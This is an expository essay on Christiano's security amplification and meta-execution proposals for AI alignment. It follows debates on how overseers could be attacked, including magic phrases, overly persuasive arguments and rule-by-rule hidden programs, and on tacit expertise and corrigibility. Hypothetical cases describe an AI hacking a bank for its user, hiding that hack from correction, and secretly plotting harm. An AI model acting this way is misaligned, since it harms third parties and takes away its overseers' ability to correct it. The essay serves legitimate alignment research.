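µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

Q′ is therefore simpler than any parent query that accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the parents' total probability. If N is 16, that share is 1/32, or 2⁻⁵, so the subquestion must leave out about five bits of information about its parent query.

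For instance, suppose 64 parent queries each have a complexity of 40 bits and each lead to 16 subquestions, including the same Q′. Q′ is then at least 64/32 = 2 times as probable as any one parent, so its complexity is at most 39 bits. If just eight parents led to Q′, the formula would guarantee only a quarter of one parent's probability. That allows a complexity of up to 42 bits, so the argument would not show that splitting had produced a simpler question. A good subquestion has to be generic enough that a worker who sees it can't guess the whole task.

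Christiano then asked whether simple queries are safe. His example was a thoughtful AI researcher whom developers had briefed on every issue they could think of. Someone who wrote a query every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week would produce about 200,000 in a year, and ten people would produce about 2 million. He suspected that if they looked for attacks instead of sampling queries at random, they would find them at least 10 to 1,000 times as often. A small team could therefore test the equivalent of 100 million random queries.

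He would be surprised if such a search found an attack on a careful overseer, and if it did, he thought developers could probably strengthen the overseer against it. He felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ queries and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰, and he didn't know where in between attacks would start. No direct search could test 10³⁰ queries, because a machine testing a billion a second would need about 30 trillion years.

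These were judgements about what people would find, not results. Christiano also said there was "no way" his definition of complexity was the right one, and he expected researchers to improve on it. The formula shows what a safe way of splitting questions would have to achieve, but it doesn't show that useful tasks can be split that way. Even if they can, the argument applies only to individual workers. Christiano listed a separate requirement, that a group of well-behaved workers must also behave well as a whole, and he left that as an open problem.

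### Three weaknesses to test it on

In October 2016, before he had this argument, Christiano tried out meta-execution on three imaginary weaknesses. He did not think he could show convincingly that it would fix any of them, only that it might.

The simplest example was a magic phrase. Suppose a worker fails badly on seeing, or even thinking of, the words "not playing solitaire." The group can't blacklist the phrase, because nobody knows it is dangerous. But one worker might see only "playing" and another only "solitaire", while a third handles a message saying that [x] does not have the property [y]. The group could then understand a sentence containing the phrase without any member putting the words together.

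A worker might still produce the phrase by accident, or an attacker might try to steer one towards it. Christiano suggested that workers vary their wording at random, so that an attacker could not reliably make them produce a particular unusual phrase. Reliability amplification could then handle the occasional accident. This defence works only if the phrase is rare. If the worker failed on seeing a phrase as common as "one more", Christiano thought there would probably be no way to help.

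An argument that is far more convincing than it should be is harder to handle, because someone eventually has to judge whether it is sound. Christiano hoped that workers could judge it more abstractly. One worker might ask whether [x] follows from [a] and [b] while others examine each part, instead of anyone reading the whole argument and seeing how it feels. The group could then review a record of those steps and ask whether they should have convinced anyone.

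Christiano saw that this could fail if an attacker constructed an argument that convinces the workers who read it, then those who review their reasoning, and so on without end. Such an argument would be an obstruction to security amplification, because no amount of repetition would make it harder to use. He found it hard to think of a plausible example, and he wasn't sure that an argument that passed every review would count as unreasonably convincing. But people who have the same blind spot each time can approve every step in an argument and still be wrong. Christiano considered it much more likely that abstract evaluation would prove impossible and that workers would have to judge arguments directly.

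His last case was a broken intuition. Some questions take twenty seconds to ask and get an immediate answer that the person can't explain. Most of these answers may be right, but a person might panic and answer irrationally when a thought experiment involves simulations and torture. An attacker could arrange a problem so that everything depends on that one answer. Christiano proposed testing the intuition by changing the surrounding argument. For example, the group might reword the question and see whether the answer stays the same.

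He again doubted that "vulnerability" was the right word for an intuition that passed every such test. In the last two cases, then, he treats whatever survives the group's own checks as probably acceptable. This is a weakness in both replies, because the same kind of person designs and carries out those checks.

Christiano thought people could settle many of these questions by trying meta-execution themselves. He had already experimented with it in a programming project called dwimmer, and the experience made him significantly more optimistic about his claims. It also left him ambivalent about whether the method was a practical way to automate programming in the short term.

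### Safe workers running an unsafe program

Eric Langlois won a prize for an objection he posted under *Prize for probable problems*. He granted that small inputs may protect each worker, but argued that the group could still be "quite vulnerable to adversarial inputs" because it could probably run any program.

A system that can do everything a Turing machine can is called Turing complete. Meta-execution easily meets this standard. One pointer can lead to a long tape of symbols, another can mark the current position on the tape, and workers can read and change one symbol at a time. Not every group organised in this way has to be Turing complete, but Langlois pointed out that systems often become so by accident. For example, the processor instruction that copies data from one place to another is enough on its own for any computation.

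He gave the example of return-oriented programming, a type of computer security attack. An attacker who can't add code to a program may still gain some control over the order in which its existing pieces run. By chaining those pieces together, the attacker can often make the program compute whatever they like, even though each piece is legitimate code.

An attack on an amplified group could work in a similar way. Suppose someone sends it a document containing thousands of rules, such as "if the symbol at [x] is 1, replace it with 0 and move to [y]." A worker who sees only one rule has no reason to object to it. If the workers treat the rules as part of the request, together they will carry out the sender's program without anyone reading a persuasive argument or wanting to do anything wrong. They will then return whatever answer the sender wanted, even if it harms the user.

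Langlois suspected that any group capable of answering general questions would have this problem, and that limiting its resources would not solve it. His argument doesn't prove that an attack would succeed. A computer can run any program, but a well-designed photo viewer displays a file without obeying instructions hidden inside it. An amplified group would likewise have to examine the material it receives without obeying instructions in it. Attackers have often made even ordinary software follow such hidden instructions, although programmers can read all of its code.

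Saunders made the objection considerably stronger by adding that the less each worker sees, the harder it is for the group to notice a harmful input and avoid it. This undermines the hope that, even if a group can run any program, harmful inputs will be hard to find or will rarely work. Someone who read the whole document might realise that it was a program and ask what it was for, but a worker who sees only two words cannot. Splitting work into smaller pieces can therefore make the system as a whole less safe, even though it makes each worker safer.

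The size of the pieces is a good example of the scheme's "free variables," as Yudkowsky called them in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. Changing the size to answer one objection strengthens another. Making the pieces smaller protects workers from persuasion but hides suspicious patterns that they could recognise in larger pieces.

Christiano had already lowered his overall goals before the prize because of a reader's comment that ruled out some lines of argument about security amplification. He cited the comment in the discussion of *Prize for probable problems*, when the same reader asked him for an argument that had changed his mind. He believed that the scheme survived "in a slightly different form."

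### What became of the idea

Christiano wrote in a note he later added to his October 2016 account that he still found the basic approach to security amplification plausible, but that it was "now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work." He had originally called meta-execution plausible, while warning that the biggest uncertainty was whether it could work at all without losing the workers' good intentions.

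People then mostly stopped discussing the idea. A reader later searched the forum LessWrong for "security amplification" and "meta-execution", found one passing reference in three years, and asked whether researchers had decided that the problem was unimportant or too hard. Another reader replied that such schemes sounded like building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and that such a bureaucracy would not necessarily behave well.

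Saunders thought that developers could already build some form of the high-bandwidth version in 2018, while the low-bandwidth version required them to solve several hard problems first, including how to divide useful work into such tiny pieces. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, he suggested that the experiments Ought was planning were probably high-bandwidth, but he thought they would still be informative about the low-bandwidth version. If people could not do a task by dividing it into 15-minute pieces, they would certainly not manage it a few words at a time. If they succeeded, researchers could try to break each piece down further.

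## What happens to expertise that people cannot put into words?

Some skills may be lost even the first time a task is divided. A fluent translator can turn an English sentence into good French within seconds but can't fully explain how. Tacit expertise is skill like this, which a person can use but cannot explain or break into steps. Wei Dai argued that an amplified group would lose such skill by dividing up the work.

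In Dai's example, a person has learned to translate by seeing many English phrases alongside their French translations. In mathematical terms, the person has seen pairs (*x*, *f*(*x*)) and built a mental model of *f*. They may be able to use this model only by reading a sentence and letting the French come to mind. Dai compared such knowledge to the connection weights deep inside a large neural network, which are useful only when the network receives the kind of input it learned from. For a translator, that input is a whole sentence with its context, so the model goes unused if each worker sees only two or three words.

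Christiano's earlier proof that amplification has hard limits also relied on a function hidden in someone's brain. But that function was random, so the proof did not show whether any useful ability was out of reach. Translation is useful enough that people pay for it, and Christiano agreed that someone who could only run their model would have "no hope" of breaking the task down.

A worker who sees only a fragment can still contribute something. If the task is to translate "She ran the meeting well" into French, a worker who sees only "ran" can list French verbs for moving fast, managing people and operating a machine. As one participant pointed out, the worker can also think up sentences in which the word would be ambiguous. But the worker can't know whether any of them resembles the real sentence, so the list will be the same whatever the sentence is. Someone else has to choose from it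 by looking at another fragment. That is probably enough to settle on "managing" here, but it is less likely to preserve a joke, or a tone of voice that depends on a whole paragraph.

### How the example began

Dai and Christiano first discussed translation in comments on Christiano's blog. The worry was that an AI system could learn to predict how highly people would rate a translation, then search for the one with the highest predicted rating. Christiano needed a safe system that would do equally well. After more careful thought, he told Dai he had "become more pessimistic".

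In early 2017, the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor wrote about a disagreement between Christiano and MIRI over whether researchers should try to align "messy" AI, produced by methods like deep learning, or develop AI from clear principles. In the comments, Dai quoted Christiano's remark. Christiano replied that he had meant only systems that model a human and then optimise against the model. But he added that the translation example might be "an insurmountable obstruction", in which case his most ambitious goal was impossible.

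That goal was to build an aligned counterpart to whatever powerful AI a research programme produced, with little extra work. He hoped the extra work would be sublinear, meaning it would grow more slowly than the work on the original project. For a project of a million hours, safety work that always adds 10 per cent would take another 100,000 hours, while safety work that grows only with the square root of the project's size would take another 1,000.

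Christiano thought the translation example was one of a few that might lead to a proof that the overhead has to be linear. Earlier obstructions had come to look surmountable, but he found it "totally plausible" that one eventually would not. He would still have found such a proof useful, because if he could show that a particular line of AI research had no safe version with low overhead, he expected to be able to convince people to treat it with care.

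By 2018, the argument had moved from searching for good translations to dividing up the sentence.

### An overseer who no longer knows French

Christiano's answer was "to go on breaking tasks down anyway" and accept the loss. The group would translate a sentence without any one translator seeing the whole sentence, and the quality would fall. After enough rounds of amplification, the agent might know no French and only be able to recommend consulting a dictionary.

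He called the human in this scheme an impoverished overseer. In effect, the developers swap a person who has a lifetime of skills for a low-bandwidth overseer. Christiano could accept the loss of particular skills as long as the overseer remained universal, because enough copies could then work out how to regain them.

A group that has forgotten French may still have access to dictionaries, grammar books, bilingual people and millions of translated sentences. Christiano wanted the agent to store what the group learned from them. In principle, this store could hold anything an agent would have learned from ordinary training. A neural network also starts with no French and learns all of it from data.

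Outside material brings back the danger of attacks, since someone hostile may have written it. Christiano conceded that the agent would have to weigh the benefits of using it against the risks. He thought he had at least separated this problem from the problem of training the agent.

Relearning a skill also requires something to learn it from. Jessica Taylor's *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* (2017) pointed to this kind of limit in ALBA, an earlier design of Christiano's built entirely out of learning. Such a design suits object recognition because people can tell the system whether it named the object correctly. It is a poor fit for philosophy because people need their own method of telling good philosophy from bad before they can give feedback, and the feedback doesn't explain where that method comes from. Translation is one of the easier cases for Christiano's reply,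 since people have already recorded an enormous number of correct translations. A doctor's sense that a patient is sicker than the test results suggest would be harder to recover if nobody had recorded when such hunches were right.

### Insight and the part that nobody writes down

A similar loss could affect new ideas as well as practised skills. In the discussion of *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, a critic of meta-execution observed that hearing an argument or explanation changes a person's mind in ways that are hard or impossible to put into words. Meta-execution discards these changes when a worker's time is up, whether after ten minutes or a day, and keeps only what the worker wrote down. The critic therefore thought that in many cases the group could not reproduce what one brain does over a longer period.

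Losing expertise that people cannot put into words could matter a great deal for creative insight. A mathematician who has spent three months on a problem can easily pass on a list of her failed attempts. But she also has a feeling that two of them came closer than the others and failed for the same reason, and her eventual idea may come from that feeling. If a new worker takes over every day, each one can read that the 14th attempt failed, but has only a few hours to form the same feeling from the notes while learning everything else the work requires.

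The critic allowed that the loss matters less when the group is aiming at a measurable benchmark than when it is supposed to follow the path a person's thinking would naturally take. A mathematical proof is close to such a benchmark. The group can try many routes and check the results, so it doesn't have to reach the proof the way a mathematician would. However, Christiano had already recognised that a powerful search might produce candidates that attack whoever checks them.

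Christiano also argued that an aligned AI needs to be competent and to keep people in control while they reflect in whatever way they prefer, but doesn't have to reach the conclusions they would reach after long reflection. This reply is reasonable for conclusions about people's own values, since people can go on thinking about those for themselves. It doesn't help with scientific insight, because if a rival AI can have the mathematician's idea and the amplified group can't, the group is less competent.

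### Working through one sentence

Christiano believed a group could translate in two stages, by working out what the text means and then expressing that meaning in the other language. Dai asked him to show one complete path through such a task, from the top question down to the smallest, with every input and output. For the first stage he chose a sentence with a subtle ambiguity: "Some of the undisciplined children in his class couldn't sit still for more than ...".

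Christiano replied with a quick sketch. The worker at the top receives a pointer to the list of words and is asked for its meaning. This worker goes through every way of cutting the list in two and, for each cut, asks other copies three things:

1. What are the most plausible meanings of the left part, and how plausible is each?
2. What are the most plausible meanings of the right part, and how plausible is each?
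3. For every pair of meanings, one from each part, what could the two parts mean together, and how plausible is that combination?

The sentence has 20 words, so it can be cut in 19 places. Most cuts produce nonsense, such as "Some of the" followed by everything else. The useful cut comes after "class". For that cut, the copies might describe the left part as a noun phrase that refers to {y} and whose use implies {x}. They might describe the right part as a verb phrase that asserts {w} about its subject and whose use implies {z}. The whole sentence then means that {x} and {z} hold and that {w} is true of {y}.

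Christiano left the contents of the brackets blank, but they are not hard to fill in. {x} could be that his class contains undisciplined children, and {y} would be some of those children. {z} could be that the occasion called for sitting still, and {w} would be that the subject could not do so for more than a few seconds. The worker who combines them needs to know only how a noun phrase and a verb phrase fit together in English, and doesn't need to see any of this.

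The group then has to rate each candidate meaning. Other copies could work out its consequences and estimate how likely those are. They could also assess whether a writer who meant that would have chosen different words, and how often people want to express such a thing.

This method easily produces the reading in which some of the undisciplined children, though perhaps not all, couldn't sit still. In a class with six undisciplined children, two of them might have been unable to. This meaning follows directly from the parts, since "some of" a group refers to members of that group.

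Christiano took the other reading to be a general claim that the undisciplined children tended to be unable to sit still. Combining the parts of the sentence in the ordinary way doesn't produce this reading, and Christiano said that the group would have to go "a lot deeper" to find it. A very large database search might show that people sometimes use the construction this way. The group could also list meanings close to the first one and ask whether a writer might have confused them. A reading found this way would start out less plausible, though the context might raise its plausibility again. Christiano added that he might have missed another grammatical reading, because he hadn't done the full analysis.

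He hadn't done it because the full tree is exponentially large. If each copy tries every cut and sends both parts to new copies, 20 words lead to more than a billion questions about what phrases mean, not counting those about plausibility. Storing and reusing the answers would reduce this to 210 questions, one for each run of consecutive words. But that works only if a phrase means the same thing regardless of the words around it, and the example is difficult because context matters.

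Dai later wrote that the sketch was less detailed and complete than he had hoped, and that the debate badly needed fully worked examples. The sketch shows how workers could find a literal meaning without anyone reading the whole sentence. But it gives much less reason to think they would notice a second meaning, which a fluent reader may see at once.

### Experts as "human transistors"

Dai also set a stricter test. Suppose H is an expert who translates better than any machine, and the amplified group must do at least as well as the best machine translator. The only method Dai could think of was for the group to imitate the machine's neural network at a very low level. H would act as a "human transistor", or perhaps a "human neuron", and ignore everything they knew about translation, including what the words meant. The group would then be like Yudkowsky's dog, which operates a computer without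 understanding the program.

Christiano replied that the group could translate by a different method that worked better, instead of imitating the network, and distillation would then copy the result. Dai asked whether Christiano had such a method in mind or expected amplification to discover one. Dai argued that if neither of them could think of one, a system that discovered it would probably already be superhuman in general.

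Christiano thought a naive version of his two-stage method would probably work, with descriptions of meaning, including connotations, becoming richer at each round of amplification. To interpret a phrase, some workers would ask whether it was an idiom or could have been produced by a rule of grammar, while others would search a database of sentences for similar constructions. To test a proposed meaning, they might ask for the most surprising consequence of asserting it.

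He gave an example of how a worker, unlike a transistor, could use real knowledge of English on a very small input. Asked for a plausible meaning of the expression "something you design for the present", the worker answers, in a notation full of pointers, that it refers to a thing and implies that the person being addressed regularly designs such things for use at the time of designing them. A worker asked for a fact that connects humans, age and the ocean might answer that young humans don't know how to swim in it.

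Dai wasn't convinced that such answers justified having a human in the system, since dictionaries already exist and aren't very expensive to produce. Christiano said that people could also give such answers for grammatical phrases of up to ten words. That is a much larger contribution than a dictionary, because no publisher could list all those phrases.

Christiano's confidence came mostly from a game in which someone names a task that seems hard to split and he proposes a way to split it. He found it "very hard to get stuck". But each split creates new subtasks, and the player has to assume that copies can handle them. Someone could keep making reasonable moves forever without reaching a good translation. The history of machine translation is another reason for doubt. Engineers spent decades building programs out of explicit grammar and dictionaries, and programs that learned from sentences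 paired with their translations overtook them. Christiano's workers would have far better judgement than the rule-based programs, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it does show that good explicit analysis is hard to assemble.

### When the steps are harder to learn than the task

Even if the two-stage method works, it requires the group to be good at linguistics. Dai pointed out that machine learning in 2018 could learn to translate but, as far as he knew, couldn't learn to apply linguistics well enough to translate that way. Amplification would have to learn linguistics, the harder skill, before it could translate, and if the model couldn't learn it, the next round would be blocked. A developer who didn't care about safety could skip linguistics and train directly on pairs of sentences.

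Universality doesn't solve this problem, because the unsafe method may still get there sooner.

Christiano accepted the general point. He wrote that learning all the subtasks must not be much harder than learning the original task. Without this restriction, his problem would be mostly trivial, because people could have HCH, the idealised tree of consultants, design an aligned AI and then hand every decision over to it.

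Christiano had a different answer for cases where a system has learned that something works but can't understand why. Suppose it notices that word A often appears with word B but has no ability to discover the reason, so it can only act on the correlation. He was happy to call such a system aligned, because a human assistant who sincerely wanted to help would have to do the same.

Christiano didn't deny that this can still end badly. An aligned system avoids disaster only if it can also notice certain things. For example, a system clever enough to devise a plan that scores well because it kills someone should also be clever enough to notice that the plan kills someone. He thought researchers could test some of these assumptions, that others would take work even to state clearly, and that some would occasionally be false. He put such failures outside his research because he saw no way to avoid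 them without making the AI less competitive, and had little reason to think them worse than other mistakes it might make.

Dai's particular example no longer holds, because language models can now both translate a sentence and explain its grammar. They learned the two skills together from huge amounts of text, without first being taught linguistics. But the objection still applies wherever direct training produces a skill before the understanding needed to break that skill into parts.

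### Predicting a molecule

Dai then offered a case in which the gap between the task and its steps looks much wider. Someone asks the system to predict a property of a molecule. A neural network can learn to do this from measurements. An overseer who knows quantum mechanics would naturally split the task into steps that simulate the molecule, but those steps would be much harder for a model to learn than the prediction. In general, an exact simulation of *n* interacting particles with two possible states each has to track 2ⁿ numbers, or about a quadrillion for 50 particles. An overseer who doesn't know quantum mechanics is worse off, because one of the subtasks would be to invent it.

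If Dai is right, H can't always write out a chain of reasoning for a model to learn from. Developers would then have to train the model directly on the right answers, as they would without amplification.

Christiano replied that nobody has to use quantum mechanics to make the prediction, and that the group should find whatever structure the ordinary trained system relies on. He noted that an unlimited tree of workers could solve the problem easily, but that once developers alternate amplification with distillation, many branches will get stuck on steps the model can't learn. The structure that works may also be opaque, a rule that predicts well for no reason anyone can find. In that case, the developers need a separate argument that it is safe to use.

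Dai asked why the group should look for opaque rules inside meta-execution. Developers already have to worry about such rules when they distil the group's work into a neural network. The overseer could instead train a separate model on measurements of real molecules, inspect it with whatever safety methods were available, and let the workers consult it in the next round.

Christiano agreed that the final scheme probably wouldn't do this work in two places, and that Dai's version was one way things could turn out, but he thought there were more natural ways to combine the two. He added that the amplified group would probably have to be able to reproduce or check most of the thinking that the trained model does implicitly, because otherwise it couldn't tell when the model was behaving dangerously.

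This condition brings back much of the original difficulty. A group that consults a molecule model no longer needs to discover the model's method, which makes the task far easier, but it still has to understand the method well enough to trust it. The group can easily catch a wrong boiling point prediction with a measurement. A model that recommends a business strategy might rely on an equally opaque rule, and the group would have no quick measurement for checking the recommendation.

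### Finding the mistake in a very large tree

Gradient descent trains a neural network by working backwards from an error and adjusting every weight slightly. Dai asked what would do this in meta-execution. A customer might return a batch of badly translated sentences, but H stays the same, and the fault could be anywhere in an enormous tree of questions.

William Saunders first suggested running several versions of a question in parallel, using different approaches. Dai replied that this wouldn't help if H misunderstood a word, or if the whole field of linguistics was wrong about some concept, because every version would contain the same mistake. Saunders agreed, but thought the group could still recover if someone told it the final answer was wrong.

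He proposed giving the workers background knowledge with each task and updating it after feedback. To find out what to update, a worker would start at the top of the tree, where the customer has supplied the right answer, and ask how each answer from the level below should change to make the result more correct. Other workers would repeat this at every level. If the translation contained one wrong word, they could find the worker that produced it, look at what that worker received, and trace the first wrong input further down.

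Dai's counterexample was a sentence with two possible meanings, to be translated into a language that forces the translator to choose between them. Suppose one part of the tree gives meaning A a score of 7, from three judgements worth 3, 2 and 2. Another part gives meaning B a score of 6, from judgements worth 4, 1 and 1. The group chooses A, and the customer says B was right. Any of the six judgements could be the bad one, and each may rest on thousands of others.

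Dai noted that a human programmer could look at one of these intermediate results and sense that it was odd, but that workers in meta-execution see too little to do this. Just finding the fault might require an even bigger tree. Distillation makes this worse because it replaces parts of the tree with a trained model whose steps nobody can follow.

Saunders answered that gradient descent doesn't identify the source of an error either. It changes everything a little and corrects any new problems in the next round. In the example, lowering each of A's judgements by 0.2 and raising each of B's by the same amount gives A a score of 6.4 and B 6.6, so the group now chooses B. A worker would handle each question once, so a round of corrections would take about as much work as the original translation. He thought workers might even do better than gradient descent, since they would understand what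 each step was for.

This works less well when the answers are words, because nobody can adjust an answer like "it is an idiom" by 0.2. If 30 yes-or-no answers might be wrong, there are more than a billion combinations to try. Saunders accepted that such a search would take exponential time, but hoped that workers could use their understanding to rule out most of the combinations.

Christiano did not expect to rely on any mechanism like this. When something went wrong, he wanted the system to add the experience to a database, or use amplification to update a short summary, and then trust whatever process made decisions from that record. He wanted a system that, with unlimited computing power, would make fewer mistakes than one trained by reinforcement learning, without having to make the same mistakes and repair them in the same way.

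Dai asked what this decision process would be. Suppose H lacks the concept of implicature, which is what a speaker suggests without stating it, as "some of the students passed" suggests that others failed. To avoid the resulting mistakes, the group would have to invent the concept, and a group that can invent missing concepts can presumably do science in general. Dai saw that this would make the proposal almost impossible to criticise, because whenever someone named a task that meta-execution couldn't do, its defenders could reply that the group would first learn to do science and then invent the right tool.

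Christiano answered that an agent trained by reinforcement learning improves without doing science, and that the amplified system should use the same mechanism. That mechanism is trial and error. Christiano had earlier called it "scary business" to search for trees that do well in practice, because doing so brings back all the usual dangers of machine learning. He now said that some trial and error was unavoidable and that developers should be careful and use little of it. For example, if someone hides a random circuit of 20 logic gates in a box and lets you see only its inputs and outputs, at some point all you can do is guess and check.

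Even with a database, someone has to decide which experiences matter. Saunders gave the example of a system that breaks a vase because it lacks the information that vases are breakable. Once the database contains that fact, a worker who looks up the vase will find it and the system will handle the vase carefully. But someone first has to work out that the missing fact caused the accident, and each worker understood only a small part of the original decision. Checking every past experience at every step would be far too slow, and neither Saunders nor Christiano had a worked-out method for summarizing those experiences well enough.

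### Impossible or only too expensive?

The human transistor, the detour through linguistics and the molecule are mainly objections about competitiveness, meaning that the safe method might work but need far more training or computing power than the ordinary one. Few of these objections show that an amplified group *cannot* do a task. A group that can run programs can imitate a translation network one neuron at a time. With enough workers, it can also simulate a molecule or test a billion possible corrections.

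In a 2017 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dai gave one reason why it would be hard to keep up with unaligned AI. An overseer may forbid a technique that looks dangerous, while a rival with a less careful overseer keeps using it. Dai thought MIRI's approach didn't have to match every rival at everything, because a safe system might pull ahead in a few especially important areas.

Insight and missing concepts also raise a question about what is possible, though a narrower one than whether a group can compute the answer. If nobody in the group can have the idea, the group has to find it by search, and the workers may no longer be able to use their judgement to control what the search produces. They may lose the same control if the group imitates an opaque network.

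Christiano's reply about relearning is strongest for skills like translation, where plentiful data can replace what the overseer lost, and weakest for skills with few recorded right answers. Dai thought a person's sense of how to be helpful might be one of these weaker cases.

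## Can a willingness to help survive being split up?

An amplified group that loses its French becomes less useful. Losing its sense of how to help people could be dangerous, because Christiano was counting on that sense to catch other mistakes. In April 2018, in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai argued that dividing up the work could destroy it in the same way as the skill of translation. His argument has five premises:

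1. Being helpful draws on knowledge about people that the helper can't put into words.
2. The helper can use this knowledge only by considering a whole request in its context.
3. Large pieces of a request expose the overseer to attacks.
4. An overseer who sees only small pieces takes requests too literally and has no independent judgement about what the user wants or needs.
5. The group could learn about helping from people outside it, but large pieces might corrupt those people too, and small pieces would leave out much of what they know.

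Dai concluded that he could see no safe way for the system to learn corrigibility.

### How a fragment hides what the user wants

Dai based his claim about tacit knowledge on what he noticed himself doing when he tried to be corrigible. He used what he knew about the user and about people in general to form a picture of the user and work out what the request meant. He then looked for a course of action that balanced the request, the user's morals and values and, above all, the user's control over what happens. He could name these steps but could not explain how he carried out most of them.

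Suppose a user writes, "Tell my sister I can't come on Saturday." A friend who knows the sister is getting married that day would ask whether the user was sure. A worker who sees only an instruction to tell [x] that [y] would have no reason to ask and would pass the message on.

The claim is convincing for cases like this but weaker for the basic parts of corrigibility. Christiano argued in *Corrigibility* that an AI doesn't need an accurate model of people to predict that they want it to turn off when they press the off button, or don't want it to lie to them. Anyone can write those two rules down, so splitting up the work might destroy the skill of helping well but leave a cruder kind of helpfulness intact.

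Complexity, as well as security, can be a reason to divide a request. Dai pointed out that one person may not be able to take in the request and its background in the time allowed, so even a high-bandwidth overseer could run into the problem. He also noted that people with a shallow grasp of a language often fail to notice that a sentence has two meanings. A worker who misses the ambiguity won't know to ask the user which meaning was intended.

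How strictly the overseer must choose between large and small pieces depends on why small ones are safe. When a commenter asked why size mattered so much, Christiano answered that people might consider an input safe for many reasons, of which he had suggested simplicity. Another way to check long inputs would make the choice easier, but the discussion produced none.

Dai considered whether the group could relearn how to be helpful by studying texts and recordings and asking people questions, much as it might relearn French. He objected that the workers would contribute little except carrying out literal instructions, so developers might as well train a machine learning system on the material directly. He also objected that anyone the group consulted would be as open to corruption as the overseer.

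The danger of corruption is smaller for material that people produced before any powerful system existed to influence them. Developers can use millions of old conversations without exposing anybody to a new argument, although those conversations will contain little guidance on situations that nobody has yet faced. Dai's other objection has held up well, since language models now learn what people usually mean by their requests directly from text. But a model that sees only two words of a request can't use this knowledge much better than a person can.

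### The hacked bank

Dai imagined asking an AI to make money for him. The AI hacks into his bank undetected, not knowing that this is against his morals. He thought splitting up the work would make such mistakes hard to avoid, because the workers could not learn much of what the overseer knew about language and the user.

Christiano called this a failure of competence rather than of corrigibility. The AI was trying to do what the user wanted but was wrong about what that was, and he expected a competent agent to avoid this mistake. He thought nobody could rule out such mistakes in general, since no AI will know everything about its user's preferences.

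He would have called the AI incorrigible if it had hidden the hack because it knew the user would correct it after finding out. It would also have been incorrigible if it had reduced the usual ways of asking for corrections or keeping people informed.

A bank investigator might find the same evidence in the innocent case and the incorrigible one. The cases differ in why the AI left no trace. An AI that hides a hack from the bank presumably knows that the bank would object, but it might believe that its user would be pleased. It is incorrigible towards the user only if it expects the user to object and acts to prevent the objection.

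Christiano thought incorrigible behaviour was easier to prevent than ignorance, because an AI can fail to know something without doing anything, whereas deceiving the user takes deliberate work. In *Corrigibility*, he argued that judging whether a plan misleads somebody is easier than inventing a plan that does. A system that can work out how to deceive its user should therefore also be able to recognise the deception and predict that the user would object.

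Under Christiano's plan, developers would reliably prevent incorrigible behaviour, find out whether this creates a "basin of attraction" around good outcomes, and make the system competent enough to be inside that basin. A basin of attraction is a region in which small errors shrink over time. Christiano compared it to the bottom of a ravine, where a walker who strays a little still ends up back on the path, while someone who strays on a balance beam falls off. An AI that only roughly understands its user's preferences can still know that the user would like it to understand those preferences better.

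In the bank case, the user might notice an unexpected deposit and ask about it. A corrigible AI would answer honestly, learn that the user objects to theft, and stop. The user would still have to deal with the bank and perhaps the police, but would not have lost control of the AI. Christiano thought the mistake was not nearly severe enough to push the system out of the basin. He accepted that Dai's argument was relevant to whether developers could prevent incorrigible behaviour, but thought it was mostly relevant to whether the system would become competent enough.

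### Two readings of "corrigible"

During the discussion, Dai realised that he had "seriously misunderstood" what Christiano meant by corrigibility. He had thought it included understanding the user and noticing ambiguities about as well as a person does. This was a reasonable reading, because the corrigible AI in Christiano's essay helps people make better decisions and clarify their preferences, as well as keeping them in control. An assistant that misunderstands its user can't give much of that help.

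Christiano explained that by "corrigible" he had meant an AI that helps with these things to the best of its abilities, not one that reaches some minimum level of helpfulness. An assistant of any skill could qualify if it sincerely tried to help, but not if it hid its mistakes. He added that even this was not exactly right, and that he had no simple definition. Dai asked him to complete the sentence "It actually means ___" so that he could correct his post. Dai eventually put a note at the top saying that he and Christiano used the word differently.

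Christiano called the post a reasonable response to what he had published, and a "reasonable but not decisive objection" to his best guess about how amplification could work. He hoped to find a core for reasoning that would never pursue incorrigible aims as it was amplified. He did not expect it to be good at understanding users and noticing ambiguities from the start, but hoped it would get better at both along the way.

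This means the small pieces no longer have to contain all of a person's skill at helping, but the group must regain that skill later. Dai pointed out that a system without it would either have to refuse everything except mechanical tasks or keep making mistakes like hacking the bank. He still wanted to know how much an amplified group of impoverished overseers could safely learn about helping people, and whether that would be enough to attract users and compete with hostile AIs.

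He also doubted that the system could learn in time. It would start with little of what people know about one another, so it might need superhuman speed or intelligence to catch up. Until then, he argued, it would be either dangerous or not generally useful. Christiano disagreed that it would be much more dangerous than a typical human assistant. He said that understanding the user is only one of many things that make an assistant safe. He added that how well a human-level AI understands people will probably depend more on the size and use of the trained model than on the early rounds of amplification.

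The same disagreement extended to the meaning of "alignment". Dai asked about an AI that commits "mindcrime" because it has not realised that its user would care. People in the discussion used that word for running simulations so detailed that the beings in them suffer. Christiano considered such an AI's mindcrime a moral error by an aligned AI. By contrast, an AI that secretly plots to kill everyone is not aligned, because it knows that people don't want to die and hides the plot for that reason.

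Dai found this hard to apply. He asked how badly an AI could misjudge its user's morals before it no longer counted as "trying to do what the user wants". He suggested measuring alignment by how much of the possible value in the universe an AI would achieve with infinite computing power. Christiano replied that this would not measure how an AI behaves with the limited computing power it actually has. He had no formal definition and thought one would be easier to find after more progress on the problem.

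*Clarifying "AI Alignment"* grew out of a private conversation between the two men about this dispute. In it, Christiano accepted that a broader definition than his own would be defensible, but he thought it would include many problems that were much less urgent and probably needed quite different methods.

Other people in the discussion used "alignment" more broadly. Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought it should mean that developers can use very capable AI for ambitious purposes without accidentally causing anything they would consider terrible. In his view, an aligned system should keep developers' moral mistakes from automatically becoming catastrophes. Dai warned that many readers had learned the term from MIRI, so when Christiano wrote about an "approach to alignment", they would think he was promising to solve far more than he was.

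### Good intentions and good results

William Saunders tried to separate two kinds of corrigibility. *Consequence corrigibility* is skill at producing outcomes that leave people in control, while *intent corrigibility* means that the system never deliberately aims for a bad outcome. He thought amplification needed a guarantee of good intent even in the worst case, but needed good consequences only on average, because no reasoner with limited time and knowledge can guarantee how things will turn out.

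His example of a failure of consequences was another bank robbery. This time the user doesn't mind the AI hacking the bank as long as the user stays out of prison. The AI underestimates the police, who trace the theft, and the user goes to prison. The user has lost control of the situation, but the AI never aimed for that.

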